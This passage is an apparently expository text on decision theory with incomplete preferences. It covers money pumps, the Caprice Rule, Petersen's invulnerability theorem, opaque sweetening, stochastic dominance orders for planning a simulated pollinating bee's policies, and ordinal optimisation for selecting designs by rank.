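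Four years later, Wentworth retracted the essay's claim that such an agent need not follow a dominated strategy. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that incomplete preferences do lead to one. It models the agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any trade that lowers it. In one example, the agent has a mushroom pizza and can trade it for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni. One member vetoes the trade for anchovy, so the agent keeps the mushroom pizza even though every member prefers pepperoni. This is the sweetening tree with different goods. The veto rule gives the same results as Wentworth's earlier rule in both trees. The two rules differ only in that a committee may accept a trade that leaves every member exactly as well off.

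Under Thornley's rule, an agent that has turned down an option will not later choose anything it considers worse than that option. In the souring tree, the law graduate may keep A or swap it for B. If she swaps, she has turned down A, so she can't take A− and must keep B. She never has to act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer A− to B. But the rule does not stop her from keeping A in the sweetening tree, where she has not yet turned down anything better.

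In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley therefore proposed a broader rule, which he calls the Caprice Rule. The agent rules out any series of trades if another available series ends in an outcome that none of the agent's utility functions ranks lower and at least one ranks higher. It then chooses freely among the rest. In the sweetening tree, the rule excludes keeping A, so the law graduate makes the first swap and may then stop at B or go on to A+.

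| Rule | Souring tree | Sweetening tree | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only strict improvements | A | A, a loss | What it has now |
| Refuse any swap that some utility function opposes | A | A, a loss | What it has now |
| Never choose something worse than an option already turned down | A or B | A (a loss), B or A+ | What it has turned down |
| Caprice Rule | A or B | B or A+ | Which swaps are coming, and either its original plan or its past options |

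The loss that Wentworth and Lorell describe occurs when an agent with preferential gaps decides on each swap separately. The agent avoids the loss if it considers the whole decision tree.

Thornley's rule about past options also relies on foresight, though less obviously. Suppose the law graduate turns down A for B, but the orchestra unexpectedly closes and the law firm now offers her only A− or A−−. Both are worse than A, so the rule forbids both. This can't happen to an agent with transitive strict preferences that knows the decision tree and predicts its own choices, because such an agent would not give up A for a future in which every outcome was worse.

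Wentworth's main objection to the Caprice Rule is that real agents seldom know which trades they will be able to make, even if they plan ahead. Thornley answers that they can treat the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose one of the law graduate's utility functions gives A, A+ and B the values 6, 7 and 4, and the other gives them 4, 5 and 7. If she swaps A for B, there is a 50 per cent chance that the recruiter will then offer A+, which she would accept. Swapping therefore gives her an even chance of A+ or B, which averages 5.5 on the first function and 6 on the second. Keeping A is worth 6 and 4. Neither option is better on both functions, so she may keep A without following a dominated plan. If the offer never comes, or comes after she has passed it up, she has had bad luck of a kind that also affects agents with complete preferences.

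### Petersen's theorem

The economist Sami Petersen set out to prove that a rule of this kind works in general. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, permits a plan at a given point in the tree if it meets two conditions:

1. The plan is strongly maximal among those still available.
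2. No plan that the agent could have followed from an earlier point was better.

Under Bradley's rule of strong maximality, the agent strikes out every option that is worse than another, then strikes out any option that ties with one already struck out, and repeats this until nothing changes. For transitive preferences the second step makes no difference, because anything that ties with a worse option is itself worse. The step can matter when preferences are Suzumura consistent but not transitive.

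Petersen's basic theorem covers finite trees that the agent knows in full and that contain no chance events. If the agent is Suzumura consistent, looks ahead and applies the rule at every step, it can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start and no others, so it never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have had. A plan that the rule permits at one point also remains permissible later, and any continuation that the rule permits later was part of a permissible plan at the start.

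The result extends to trees with chance events if the agent's preferences are stable and the probability of each event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent works backwards from the end of the tree, the result holds without the condition on probabilities. Such an agent still needs the second part of the rule, since Petersen shows that working backwards with strong maximality alone can end in a dominated outcome.

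The four offers in Gustafsson's pump show how the rule works. The possible results are A, A−, A−−, B and B−. Three of these are worse than another available result, which leaves A and B. The law graduate refuses the first two offers. She may then either accept B or keep A by refusing both B and B−, and she pays nothing in either case.

This conflicts with separability. At the fourth offer, a person who has never had the chance to choose B may accept B−, but the law graduate may not, although the two face the same choice and have the same preferences. Gustafsson would say that she is treating a sunk cost as a reason, because B is gone whatever she does. Petersen's answer is that the rule applies only when an agent prefers neither option, so it never requires an agent to choose what it likes less. This answer seems strong enough to show that the pump does not prove irrationality. If an agent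 may decide such a case by tossing a coin, it is hard to see why it may not decide by remembering what it has refused. But gaps are still a disadvantage, because an agent with complete preferences could avoid the loss without remembering anything.

The economist Peter Hammond proves that a behaviour rule can avoid predictably regrettable consequences in every decision tree with chance events only if the preferences behind it are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. This is closer to a coherence theorem than anything in the table above. It seems to conflict with Petersen's proof that an agent with gaps can avoid every foreseeable loss, so the two results must rest on different standards of acceptable behaviour. Hammond's theorem can therefore count against gaps only if there is a reason to accept Hammond's more demanding standard.

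### Do the gaps close over time?

The main objection to these rules is that they protect the agent by gradually removing its gaps, an effect known as trammelling. After the law graduate has given up A for B, she will refuse A−, just as if she preferred B to A−. After enough choices, she might act in every situation like someone with a complete ranking. This matters to researchers who want to build AI systems with lasting gaps.

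For an agent that knows its whole decision tree, the answer depends on what it means for a gap to close. Wentworth argues that under Petersen's rule the gaps all close at the start, because the agent somehow picks one permissible plan and then acts as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen replies that this confuses what the agent does with what it had to do. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have walked the other way.

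Repeated choices can show the difference. Suppose that in separate problems the law graduate sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A, varies in the same way between A+ and B, but always picks A+ over A. The sweetening test is used to detect this pattern, which no complete and transitive ranking predicts if she varies her choice only between options that tie. But an observer who sees her go through one decision tree once can always find a complete ranking that fits her choices. Petersen's reply therefore works if the question is which plans her preferences allow, but it is less useful to someone who will switch on one machine once and cares only about what it does.

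Unexpected choices are harder for Petersen's position. Suppose the law graduate chose B over A, believing the choice was final, and is then offered A−, which she had no plan for. Petersen extends his rule so that an agent never takes an option if it knew it could have had a better one earlier. The graduate must now keep B, because she turned down A, which is better than A−. She could have taken either B or A− if the recruiter had offered only those two from the start, so because of her earlier choice she must now choose as if she preferred B to A−.

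Petersen gives limits on how far this can go, all for trees without chance events:

- If the new choices bring no new outcomes, no gap closes.
- If they do bring new outcomes, the agent can still choose freely among those that are incomparable with one another and not worse than any other outcome.
- If the outcomes fall into separate classes, with every pair inside a class comparable and no pair across classes comparable, there are always at least as many outcomes left open as there are classes.

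For example, if all law jobs were comparable with each other but none were comparable with any orchestra place, the best law job and the best orchestra place would always remain open to her.

The last of these guarantees does not fit the usual examples of gaps. A £100 rise does not make the law job better than the orchestra, but a large enough rise presumably would. The law job with that larger rise would be comparable with both A and B, which are not comparable with each other, so the outcomes would not fall into separate classes. The second guarantee still applies, but it protects only the gaps between the best available outcomes.

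Thornley accepts that an agent following his rule may fill in its preferences as it goes. Each refusal rules out worse options, so after turning down a law job at £60,000, the agent takes no law job it considers worse than that one. He points out that the ranking becomes complete only after the agent has faced a sufficiently wide range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. How fast the gaps close also depends on how long the agent remembers its refusals. If it forgets them when a new problem begins, its gaps return, but so does the risk of a loss across two problems.

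### Closing gaps in advance

*Why Not Subagents?* gives a different argument for why gaps would disappear. The members of the pizza committee could agree in advance to accept anchovy and then trade it for pepperoni. Every member gains, so an agent with gaps, and anyone who designs or trains it, has a reason to make such commitments. Wentworth and Lorell argue that once no more such improvements are possible, the agent acts as though it were maximising a single utility function.

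Thornley replies that an agent with foresight gains nothing from the agreement, because the Caprice Rule already leads it to make the first trade. The argument has more force when a far-sighted designer chooses the preferences of an agent that will consider only one trade at a time. Even then, it depends on which trades the agent is likely to meet. Suppose it will face one of two situations. In one, choosing B leads on to A+, so choosing A is a mistake. In the other, choosing A leads on to B+, so choosing B is a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability p and the situations are equally likely, its chance of a mistake is

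0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is, so committing it to A or to B does not help. If the first situation has a probability of 0.6, committing the agent to B reduces the chance of a mistake to 0.4. A designer who knows this much may well close the gap, although doing so also means that the agent never gets A or B+. To reduce the chance of a mistake any further, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can avoid the loss without closing the gap.

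Thornley concedes a related weakness. An agent that strictly prefers A to B usually has a reason to protect that preference, because if it came to prefer B, it would make choices that it now considers worse. This reason doesn't apply to preferential gaps. If the law graduate came to prefer the orchestra, she would choose it, and she has no objection to that now. So even if her gaps never lead her into a loss, she may not mind if they disappear.

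## Comparing gambles and policies when outcomes are only partly ranked

An agent with preferential gaps may have to choose between gambles some of whose prizes it cannot compare. If it prefers every prize of one gamble to every prize of the other, it should choose that gamble. In other cases, philosophers disagree about what its preferences require. The best-known of these cases involves two prizes and a coin toss.

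### A pay rise in a sealed envelope

Suppose the recruiter tosses a fair coin where the law graduate can't see it. If it lands heads, he puts the contract for the law job (A) in the left envelope and the contract for the orchestra place (B) in the right one. If it lands tails, he does the reverse. He then adds a small pay rise to whichever contract is on the left, seals both envelopes and lets her take one.

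Two utility functions represent her preferences. One assigns 10 to A and 4 to B, the other assigns 4 to A and 10 to B, and the pay rise adds 1 under both.

| | Heads | Tails | Average of u₁ | Average of u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A+ | B+ | (11 + 5)/2 = 8 | (5 + 11)/2 = 8 |
| Right | B | A | (4 + 10)/2 = 7 | (10 + 4)/2 = 7 |

Both functions favour the left envelope, but she would have no preference if she could see the coin. On heads, u₁ ranks A+ above B and u₂ ranks B above A+, and on tails they also disagree about B+ and A.

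Philosophers call this puzzle opaque sweetening. It comes from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010), and *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents it with two holidays in closed boxes and $20 added to one box. The puzzle arises only if the agent still has no preference between the options after one is slightly improved. If the law graduate were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer the contents of the left envelope however the coin had landed.

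Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the left envelope. They start with money. One gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first does worse on tails, but it offers the same chances of larger sums, so anyone who likes money should take it. This is an application of stochastic dominance, which requires an agent to prefer G to G′ if two conditions hold:

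- For every possible prize, G is at least as likely as G′ to give something at least as good.
- For some prize, G is more likely to do so.

Stochastic dominance rests on the idea that only the prizes and their probabilities matter, not which side of the coin goes with which prize. The left envelope offers the same even chance of each career as the right one, but with more pay. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, also holds that agents should use stochastic dominance when some prizes are not comparable.

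On the opposing view, she may rationally have no preference. She knows that if she looked inside the envelopes, she would not prefer what was in the left one, so it seems strange to require her to prefer it while she knows less. Francis and Gustafsson reply that agents should not always adopt the attitudes they expect to have later. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. The law graduate is certain she won't be indifferent once she sees the coin, but she should be indifferent now. Similarly, someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that a fully informed person would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but betting can still be irrational. A defender of the opposing view therefore has to explain why agents should defer more to a future lack of preference than to these other attitudes.

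Another defence is that the purpose of choosing well among gambles is to get prizes one prefers, and the left envelope can't contain anything she prefers to what is in the right one. One way to make this precise is to ignore every state in which the prizes are incomparable and to compare the gambles on the states that remain. But this produces a cycle among three gambles, each state having a probability of one third:

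| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

All three gambles offer equal chances of the same three prizes, but G₁ beats G₂ because of state 1, G₂ beats G₃ because of state 2, and G₃ beats G₁ because of state 3.

Francis and Gustafsson suggest looking at the reasons behind the preferences. In their version the careers are law, which pays better, and poetry, which is more fulfilling. Both envelopes offer the same chance of a fulfilling career, and the left one offers more money on average. The left envelope is therefore better for pay and equal for fulfilment, even though neither of its possible contents is preferred to its counterpart on the right. This reply is strong when the lack of preference comes from separate considerations that the agent could weigh one at a time, but weaker when she can't say what it rests on.

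### The Never Worse Principle

Some opponents of stochastic dominance forbid preferences that others merely allow an agent to lack. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (Doody, 2019) discusses the Never Worse Principle, which forbids an agent to prefer one option to another that never does worse. The right envelope never does worse than the left one, so the principle forbids the law graduate to prefer left. Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences must violate transitivity if it obeys this principle.

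The two can conflict, as in this example. Let C be a temporary job that the law graduate ranks well below both A and B. She will draw one of three equally likely tickets, and must choose beforehand what each ticket will give her. The sums of money involved are too small to close the gap between A and B.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | A + £3 | B + £3 | C |
| Draw 2 | C | B + £2 | A + £2 |
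| Draw 3 | B + £1 | C | A + £1 |
| Draw 4 | B | A | C |

Draws 1 and 2 both give the orchestra place on ticket 2, and draw 1 pays more there. On the other tickets they offer the same chances of A and C, but draw 1 adds more money to A. She can compare A with C, so the gap between A and B has no bearing on the choice, and she should prefer draw 1. The Never Worse Principle allows this, because draw 2 does worse on ticket 1. By the same reasoning she should prefer draw 2 to draw 3, and draw 3 to draw 4. Transitivity then requires her to prefer draw 1 to draw 4. But the Never Worse Principle forbids that preference, because draw 4 never does worse than draw 1. She can't compare their prizes on tickets 1 and 2, and they tie on ticket 3.

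Doody points out that an agent with intransitive preferences is open to a money pump, and argues that this pump is more serious than the money pump for completeness. The law graduate could exchange draw 1 for draw 4, then pay a few pence for each move, to draw 3, to draw 2 and back to draw 1. Since she is free to refuse the first exchange, this pump isn't forcing. An agent that remembers what it has given up could also avoid the loss, as it could in the souring tree. So the example shows that the principle makes an agent's preferences intransitive, but not that the agent must lose money.

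The same draws strengthen the case for the left envelope. Francis and Gustafsson's main argument relies on transitivity, on stochastic reasoning about prizes that the agent can compare, and on the sure-thing principle, which allows an agent to ignore any state in which two gambles give the same result. Premises like these already lead from draw 1 to draw 4. Ticket 3 gives C in both, so the sure-thing principle lets the agent ignore it. That leaves an even chance of A + £3 or B + £3 against an even chance of B or A, which is the choice between the envelopes. Anyone who denies that the law graduate must prefer left has to reject one of these premises, none of which is about incomparable prizes. I think that is harder to justify than giving up the thought about looking inside the envelopes.

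### Negative Dominance and independence

A weaker principle about unranked prizes, which Lederman calls Negative Dominance, poses a problem even for people who would take the left envelope. Under this principle, an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. The envelopes satisfy this condition because the left one might contain A+ and the right one might contain A, though not on the same toss.

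In Lederman's example, a consumer likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The pair (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges. She has no preference between (4, −2) and no trade, (0, 0), or between (−2, 4) and no trade. She is then offered a coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4). On average she would gain an apple and an orange, and she prefers (1, 1) to no trade. But the toss will give her one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to no trade. Under Negative Dominance, she therefore may not prefer the coin toss to no trade.

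Lederman proves that this conflicts with independence, assuming that more fruit is always better and that she considers a gamble exactly as good as its average when its prizes differ in only one kind of fruit.

1. An even chance of (−4, 0) or (4, 0) is as good as no trade, and so is an even chance of (0, −4) or (0, 4).
2. By independence, an equal mixture of these two gambles is also as good as no trade. It gives each of the four results a probability of one quarter.
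3. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4), and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By independence, the gamble is now better than no trade.
4. Group the four results differently. (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in apples and average (−2, 4). (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in oranges and average (4, −2).
5. By independence, the improved gamble is as good as a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2), so she must prefer that coin toss to no trade.

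The result doesn't depend on exact averages. Lederman derives it for consumers who dislike risk or who value each extra apple less than the last, and for consumers who will accept a trade if the gain is large enough.

In response, Lederman explores giving up independence. He constructs a theory in which a gamble is as good as its average whenever the agent can compare all its prizes with each other, and proves that this is consistent with Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance. The theory has an awkward consequence at step 2, where the mixture is not as good as no trade although both gambles in it are. Decision theorists often explain violations of independence by saying that people care about the worst that can happen. He does not see how that explanation could apply here, so this violation would need a new justification.

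Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance instead. Suppose one job pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a coin toss between a job that pays $100,000 with 55 days and one that pays $200,000 with 5 days, for an average of $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts would choose the first job over the coin toss, even if she did not prefer it to either of the jobs she could get from the toss.

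Repeated gambles also count against Negative Dominance. If the consumer takes the fruit gamble twice, she has a one in four chance of (8, −4), a one in four chance of (−4, 8) and a one in two chance of (2, 2). She prefers (2, 2) to no trade, so Negative Dominance allows her to prefer taking the gamble twice to not trading, even though it forbids her to prefer taking it once to not trading.

An agent can keep both principles if it drops the assumption about averages. Lederman shows that they are compatible for an agent that prefers one gamble to another only when every utility function consistent with its ranking of prizes ranks the first gamble higher. Such an agent uses only the order of the prizes and leaves many pairs of gambles unranked.

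### Three orders on policies

A robot's planner faces the same problem on a larger scale, because each policy is a gamble over courses of events. Rahmani and colleagues adopt three methods, defined by William Massey in 1987, for extending a partial ranking of outcomes to a ranking of policies. Each method uses a list of target sets. One policy dominates another if it is at least as likely to end in each target set on the list, and more likely to end in at least one.

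- **The weak order** has a target for each outcome, containing everything at least as good as that outcome.
- **The weak\* order** also has a target for each outcome, containing everything except that outcome and those it is at least as good as.
- **The strong order** uses every set that is closed upwards, meaning that if it contains an outcome, it also contains everything at least as good.

The three agree when the ranking of outcomes is complete, but they can differ when it has gaps. In Bob's ranking of pollination results, for example, w is best, z is worst, and x and y are unranked against each other. Suppose a cautious policy gives w, x, y and z probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, while an ambitious one gives them 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3.

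| Target | Cautious | Ambitious | Orders that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.3 | 0.5 | weak, strong |
| w or x | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | all three |
| w or y | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | all three |
| w, x or y | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7 | weak\*, strong |

The weak order ranks the ambitious policy higher, the weak\* order ranks the cautious one higher, and the strong order ranks neither above the other. In this garden, the chance of avoiding the worst result has no effect on the weak order, and the chance of getting the best result has no effect on the weak\* order.

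Utilities show what is at stake. If z is worth 0, the cautious policy's average minus the ambitious policy's average is

0.2 × [u(x) + u(y) − u(w)]

So the cautious policy is better exactly when x and y together are worth more than w. Bob's ranking doesn't determine whether they are, so the strong order leaves the two policies unranked. The weak order ranks them as if w were worth more than x and y combined, and the weak\* order ranks them as if w were worth less. Both therefore go beyond the information in Bob's ranking. In the earlier multi-utility example, one of Bob's utility functions gave x and y values of 0.8 and 0.4, the other gave them 0.5 and 0.7, and both gave w a value of 1. The cautious policy averages 0.66 on both functions and the ambitious one 0.62, so the weak order favours the policy that is worse on both.

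Lederman reports a more striking counterexample from Jeffrey Sanford Russell, which carries over to the garden.

One policy gives a 70 per cent chance of w and a 30 per cent chance of z. Another gives equal chances of w, x and y. The weak order ranks the first policy higher, despite its risk of z, because 70 per cent exceeds the second policy's chances of w (33 per cent), of w or x (67 per cent) and of w or y (67 per cent). Lederman therefore uses a stricter definition of stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if their probabilities can be divided and paired so that each part of the first is at least as good as its partner and some part is better. For finitely many outcomes, this amounts to the strong order.

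Francis and Gustafsson's definition of stochastic dominance matches the weak order, so the same counterexample applies to it. Their verdict on the envelopes still holds, since A+ pairs with A and B+ with B, and all three orders rank left higher. A planner that compares policies in any of these ways in effect rejects the Never Worse Principle, as they do, because it considers only the probability of each outcome.

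### From a partial ranking to a planning problem

Rahmani and colleagues turn a ranking like Bob's into a problem that existing software can solve. Bob first states his goals in linear temporal logic on finite traces, a formal language for describing the order of events. Besides the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), it has symbols for "at the next step" (○), "at some point" (◇), "from now on" (□) and "until" (U). With t, d and o standing for the pollination of tulips, daisies and orchids, result y is

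(¬d ∧ ¬o) U (t ∧ □(¬d ∧ ¬o))

This means that the bee does not pollinate daisies or orchids before it pollinates tulips, or from then on. For w, the second bracket becomes t ∧ ○◇(d ∨ o), which means that the bee pollinates tulips and later pollinates daisies or orchids.

The method also handles goals that overlap, unlike Bob's four results, which exclude one another. If a user prefers "tulips and daisies" to "tulips", a flight that pollinates both meets both goals. For each flight, the method drops any goal if the flight also meets a better one. One flight then ranks at least as high as another if each of its remaining goals is at least as good as one of the other flight's remaining goals.

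The next step is to build a preference automaton. An automaton is a simple machine that reads events one at a time and moves between a finite number of states. Standard methods translate each goal into an automaton that tracks whether the events so far satisfy it. Running these side by side gives a single automaton, whose state shows which goals the bee would have met if it stopped now. The algorithm groups states with the same best goals and records Bob's preferences between the groups. For the garden, six states are enough, and the letters in brackets show the result if the bee stops there:

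```
nothing (z) --tulips---> only tulips (y)  --another flower--> w
nothing (z) --daisies--> only daisies (z) --another flower--> x
nothing (z) --orchids--> only orchids (z) --another flower--> x
```

The planner then combines the automaton with the MDP that describes the garden to form a product. Each state of the product pairs the physical situation, such as the bee's position and the weather, with the automaton's current state. The automaton's state records everything about the past that matters to Bob, so the planner can choose an action using only the current pair.

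In the last step, each target set becomes an objective, which is to maximise the probability of ending in that set. Under the weak order, the bee has three objectives: to end in w, in w or x, and in w or y. This is a multi-objective MDP, in which each policy has a list of values instead of one. Rahmani and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy in the product yields a policy for the original garden that no other policy dominates under the chosen order. The main step in the proof shows that the probability of ending in a target set is the same in both models, so comparing lists of values is the same as comparing policies by the stochastic order.

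An earlier version of the work, *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022), covered only the weak order and required the user to supply the automaton.

The strong order makes the fewest assumptions about values, but it can require far more objectives. If ten mutually incomparable results lay between the best and the worst, the weak and weak\* orders would each have 11 objectives, and the strong order would have 1,024.

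### The bee in the garden

Rahmani and colleagues tested the method on a simulated garden divided into cells. The bee's battery lasts 12 steps. A bird wanders through part of the garden, and the bee must hide whenever they share a cell. The bee also can't pollinate in the rain, which has a 20 per cent chance of starting at the first step and becomes more likely at each dry step after that. In one version of the test, the bee always moves in the intended direction. In the other, it does so 70 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to one side.

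The MDP had 10,460 states and the product had 36,649. Building both took about five seconds. For each stochastic order, Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for the objectives and computed the best policy for each set. No policy dominated another computed for the same order. This result follows from the theorem, so it checks the program more than it tests whether the policies suit Bob.

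The weights turn the objectives back into a reward. Each ending earns the sum of the weights of the targets that contain it, and the planner uses the ordinary Bellman recursion to find the policy with the highest average reward. Under the weak order, w belongs to all three targets, x and y to one each, and z to none. So if the weights add up to 1, w is worth 1, x is worth the weight on "w or x", y is worth the weight on "w or y", and z is worth 0. The table gives four of the policies for the weak order when the bee moves reliably.

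| Value of x | Value of y | Chance of w | Chance of x | Chance of y | Chance of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.541 | 0.318 | 6.8% | 80.6% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.412 | 0.122 | 11.0% | 68.9% | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.488 | 0.455 | 24.0% | 15.8% | 59.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.223 | 0.349 | 23.9% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 0.9% |

No choice of weights raises the chance of w much above 24 per cent. The bee needs all 12 steps to reach w, so a single delay from the bird or badly timed rain rules it out. The values alone do not determine which result is most likely. In the third row, x is worth slightly more than y, but the bee ends with y far more often. It can reach the tulips in 7 steps, which secures y and leaves a chance of going on to w. Starting with another flower gives up the chance of w.

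With equal weights and reliable movement, all three orders give a 24.1 per cent chance of w, 5.3 per cent of x, 69.9 per cent of y and 0.7 per cent of z. When the bee may slip, the tulips become much harder to reach in time, and it mostly settles for x instead.

| Order | Value of x and of y under equal weights | Chance of w | Chance of x | Chance of y | Chance of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1/3 | 0.8% | 82.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
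| Strong | 1/2 | 0.2% | 93.1% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Weak\* | 2/3 | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |

### Choosing one policy

The bee can follow only one policy, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the non-dominated policies that should be. Computing all of them is generally infeasible, so a list for Bob to choose from would include only some of them. Rahmani and colleagues choose a policy by fixing the weights.

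Fixing the weights amounts to giving Bob a cardinal utility function. In the first row of the table of weak-order policies, the planner acts as if x were worth 0.541 times as much as w, and y 0.318 times as much, so it ranks x above y, although Bob ranked neither above the other. With equal weights, the planner treats x and y as equally good, although Bob left them unranked rather than tied.

The utilities that equal weights produce depend on the stochastic order, so equal weights aren't a neutral choice. As the last table shows, they make x and y each worth a third of w under the weak order, half of it under the strong order and two thirds under the weak\* order. Under the weak order, every target contains w, and only a target containing every outcome can contain both x and y, so no weights can make x and y together worth more than w. Under the weak\* order, no weights can make them together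 worth less than w. Only the strong order's weights can produce every utility function that respects Bob's ranking.

Bob could supply the missing utilities by calibration, as Alice did, unless he has a real gap between x and y. If he does, whoever sets the weights decides between them for him, and the finished policy doesn't show that he had left the question open.

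## Selecting good designs by rank rather than by value

The planner for Bob's bee had to supply numbers that his preferences lacked. Engineers often have the opposite problem. Each of their options has a number, but measuring it takes a long time. Suppose a company must choose among 1,000 warehouse layouts and wants the highest average daily profit. Simulating one day takes several minutes of computing time, and the result varies randomly, so estimating the average accurately for every layout would take too long.

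Y. C. Ho, R. S. Sreenivas and P. Vakili proposed ordinal optimisation for such problems in 1992. They argued that engineers should concentrate on finding good designs instead of accurately estimating how well each one performs. The method ranks designs by estimated performance, because the order becomes reliable long before the estimates become accurate. It also looks for a design that is good enough, such as one in the top 5 per cent, rather than the best. Differences in daily profit have a size, unlike differences between the inspectors' grades of bad, fair and good, but ordinal optimisation ignores that size when selecting designs.

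### Why order is easier to learn

Suppose each layout's daily profit follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £2,000, and layout A earns £1,000 a day more than layout B on average. After n simulated days, the estimate of a layout's average profit has a standard error of £2,000/√n. For 50 days this is £283, or 0.14 times the standard deviation of daily profit. To halve the standard error, the company must simulate four times as many days.

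The company gets the order wrong only if B's estimated average is higher than A's. The difference between the two estimates has a mean of £1,000 and a standard deviation of £2,000 × √(2/n), which is £400 for 50 days. To get the order wrong after 50 days, the estimated difference must be at least 2.5 standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of about 0.6 per cent.

| Simulated days for each layout | Standard error of each average | Chance of the wrong order |
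|---|---|---|
| 25 | £400 | 3.9% |
| 50 | £283 | 0.6% |
| 100 | £200 | 0.02% |
| 200 | £141 | 0.00003% |

For a gap δ between the true averages and a standard deviation σ, the chance of the wrong order is at most

½ exp(−nδ² / 4σ²)

In this example, that limit falls to a tenth of its value with about 37 more days for each layout. Getting one more correct digit in the estimate of a layout's profit would take 100 times as many days. The textbook chapter *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals* compares the two tasks to holding a box in each hand. Almost anyone can tell which box is heavier, but estimating the difference in weight is hard.

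The contrast is partly due to the different ways of measuring error. The chance that the estimated difference is wrong by more than £1,000 in either direction also falls exponentially, and it is exactly twice the chance of the wrong order. Order is easy to learn because an error smaller than the gap leaves the order unchanged. If the gap were £100, the company would need 5,000 days for each layout to reduce the chance of the wrong order to 0.6 per cent.

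### When the error falls exponentially

Dai (1996), in *Convergence Properties of Ordinal Comparison*, proved that as a regenerative simulation continues, the chance of the wrong order falls exponentially for several common performance measures. A regenerative simulation repeatedly returns to a state where it starts afresh, as a queue does when it empties. He also proved that the chance of the right order rises steadily for averages of normally distributed results as the simulation continues.

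The exponential rate depends on how often extreme results occur. Fu and Jin (2001), in *On the convergence rate of ordinal comparisons of random variables*, showed that the critical condition is a finite moment generating function, the average of exp(θX) for a result X and a number θ near zero. Distributions that meet this condition, such as the normal and exponential distributions, are called light-tailed.

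With heavier tails, a single extreme result can reverse the order. Suppose the chance that a day's profit exceeds £x is proportional to 1/x³. One day with a profit of roughly n times the gap can reverse the order of two n-day averages. The chance of such a day among n days falls only in proportion to 1/n², so doubling the number of days divides this risk by four.

### Good enough instead of best

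The second idea of ordinal optimisation is goal softening. Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, define it using the good-enough set G, which contains the g truly best designs, and the selected set S, which contains the s designs the engineer picks. The alignment probability is the chance that G and S share at least k designs.

Traditional optimisation sets g, s and k to 1, which Lau and Ho compare to "hitting one speeding bullet with another". A softer goal needs far less searching. About 90 designs drawn at random from a huge collection have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one from the top 5 per cent, while the same chance of including one from the top 0.005 per cent requires about 92,000. Lau and Ho therefore start with 1,000 random designs, which are almost certain to include some from the top 5 per cent, and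 select from those.

The simplest rule is the blind pick, in which the engineer selects designs at random without simulating any of them. If there are N designs, the alignment probability is

P(|G ∩ S| ≥ k) = Σ C(g, i) C(N − g, s − i) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the sum runs from i = k to the smaller of g and s. When k = 1, this simplifies to

1 − C(N − g, s) / C(N, s)

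If the company picks 50 of its 1,000 layouts at random, it has about a 0.93 probability of getting at least one of the top 50, a 0.73 probability of getting at least two, and only a 0.05 probability of getting the best one. Lau and Ho calculate that 67 random picks include at least one of the top 67 with probability 0.99.

The company still has to find out which of the selected layouts is good, but it now has 50 to study carefully instead of 1,000. If it could compare layouts without error, it could find the best of the 50 in 49 comparisons. In *Quantum ordinal optimization under a fixed comparison budget*, Wu (2026) proves that no classical procedure limited to 49 exact comparisons has a higher guaranteed chance of finding a layout in the top 50 than this one.

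A high rank does not guarantee a high value. Lau and Ho stress that designs in the top 5 per cent may perform much worse than the best one. In a collection of 10 billion designs, a design at the edge of the top 1 per cent has about 100 million designs ahead of it. Lau and Ho therefore recommend using ordinal optimisation to narrow a search before applying other methods.

### The horse race

In the horse race rule, the engineer simulates every design briefly, ranks the designs by their results and selects the top s. Lau and Ho used simulations to find out how large s must be. They spread the true performances of 1,000 designs along one of 88 curves, added random noise and recorded how many of the top designs ended up in the selected set. They repeated this 10,000 times, grouped the curves into five shapes, and fitted a formula to the largest selected set that any curve of each shape required:

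s = e^Z₀ × k^ρ × g^γ + η

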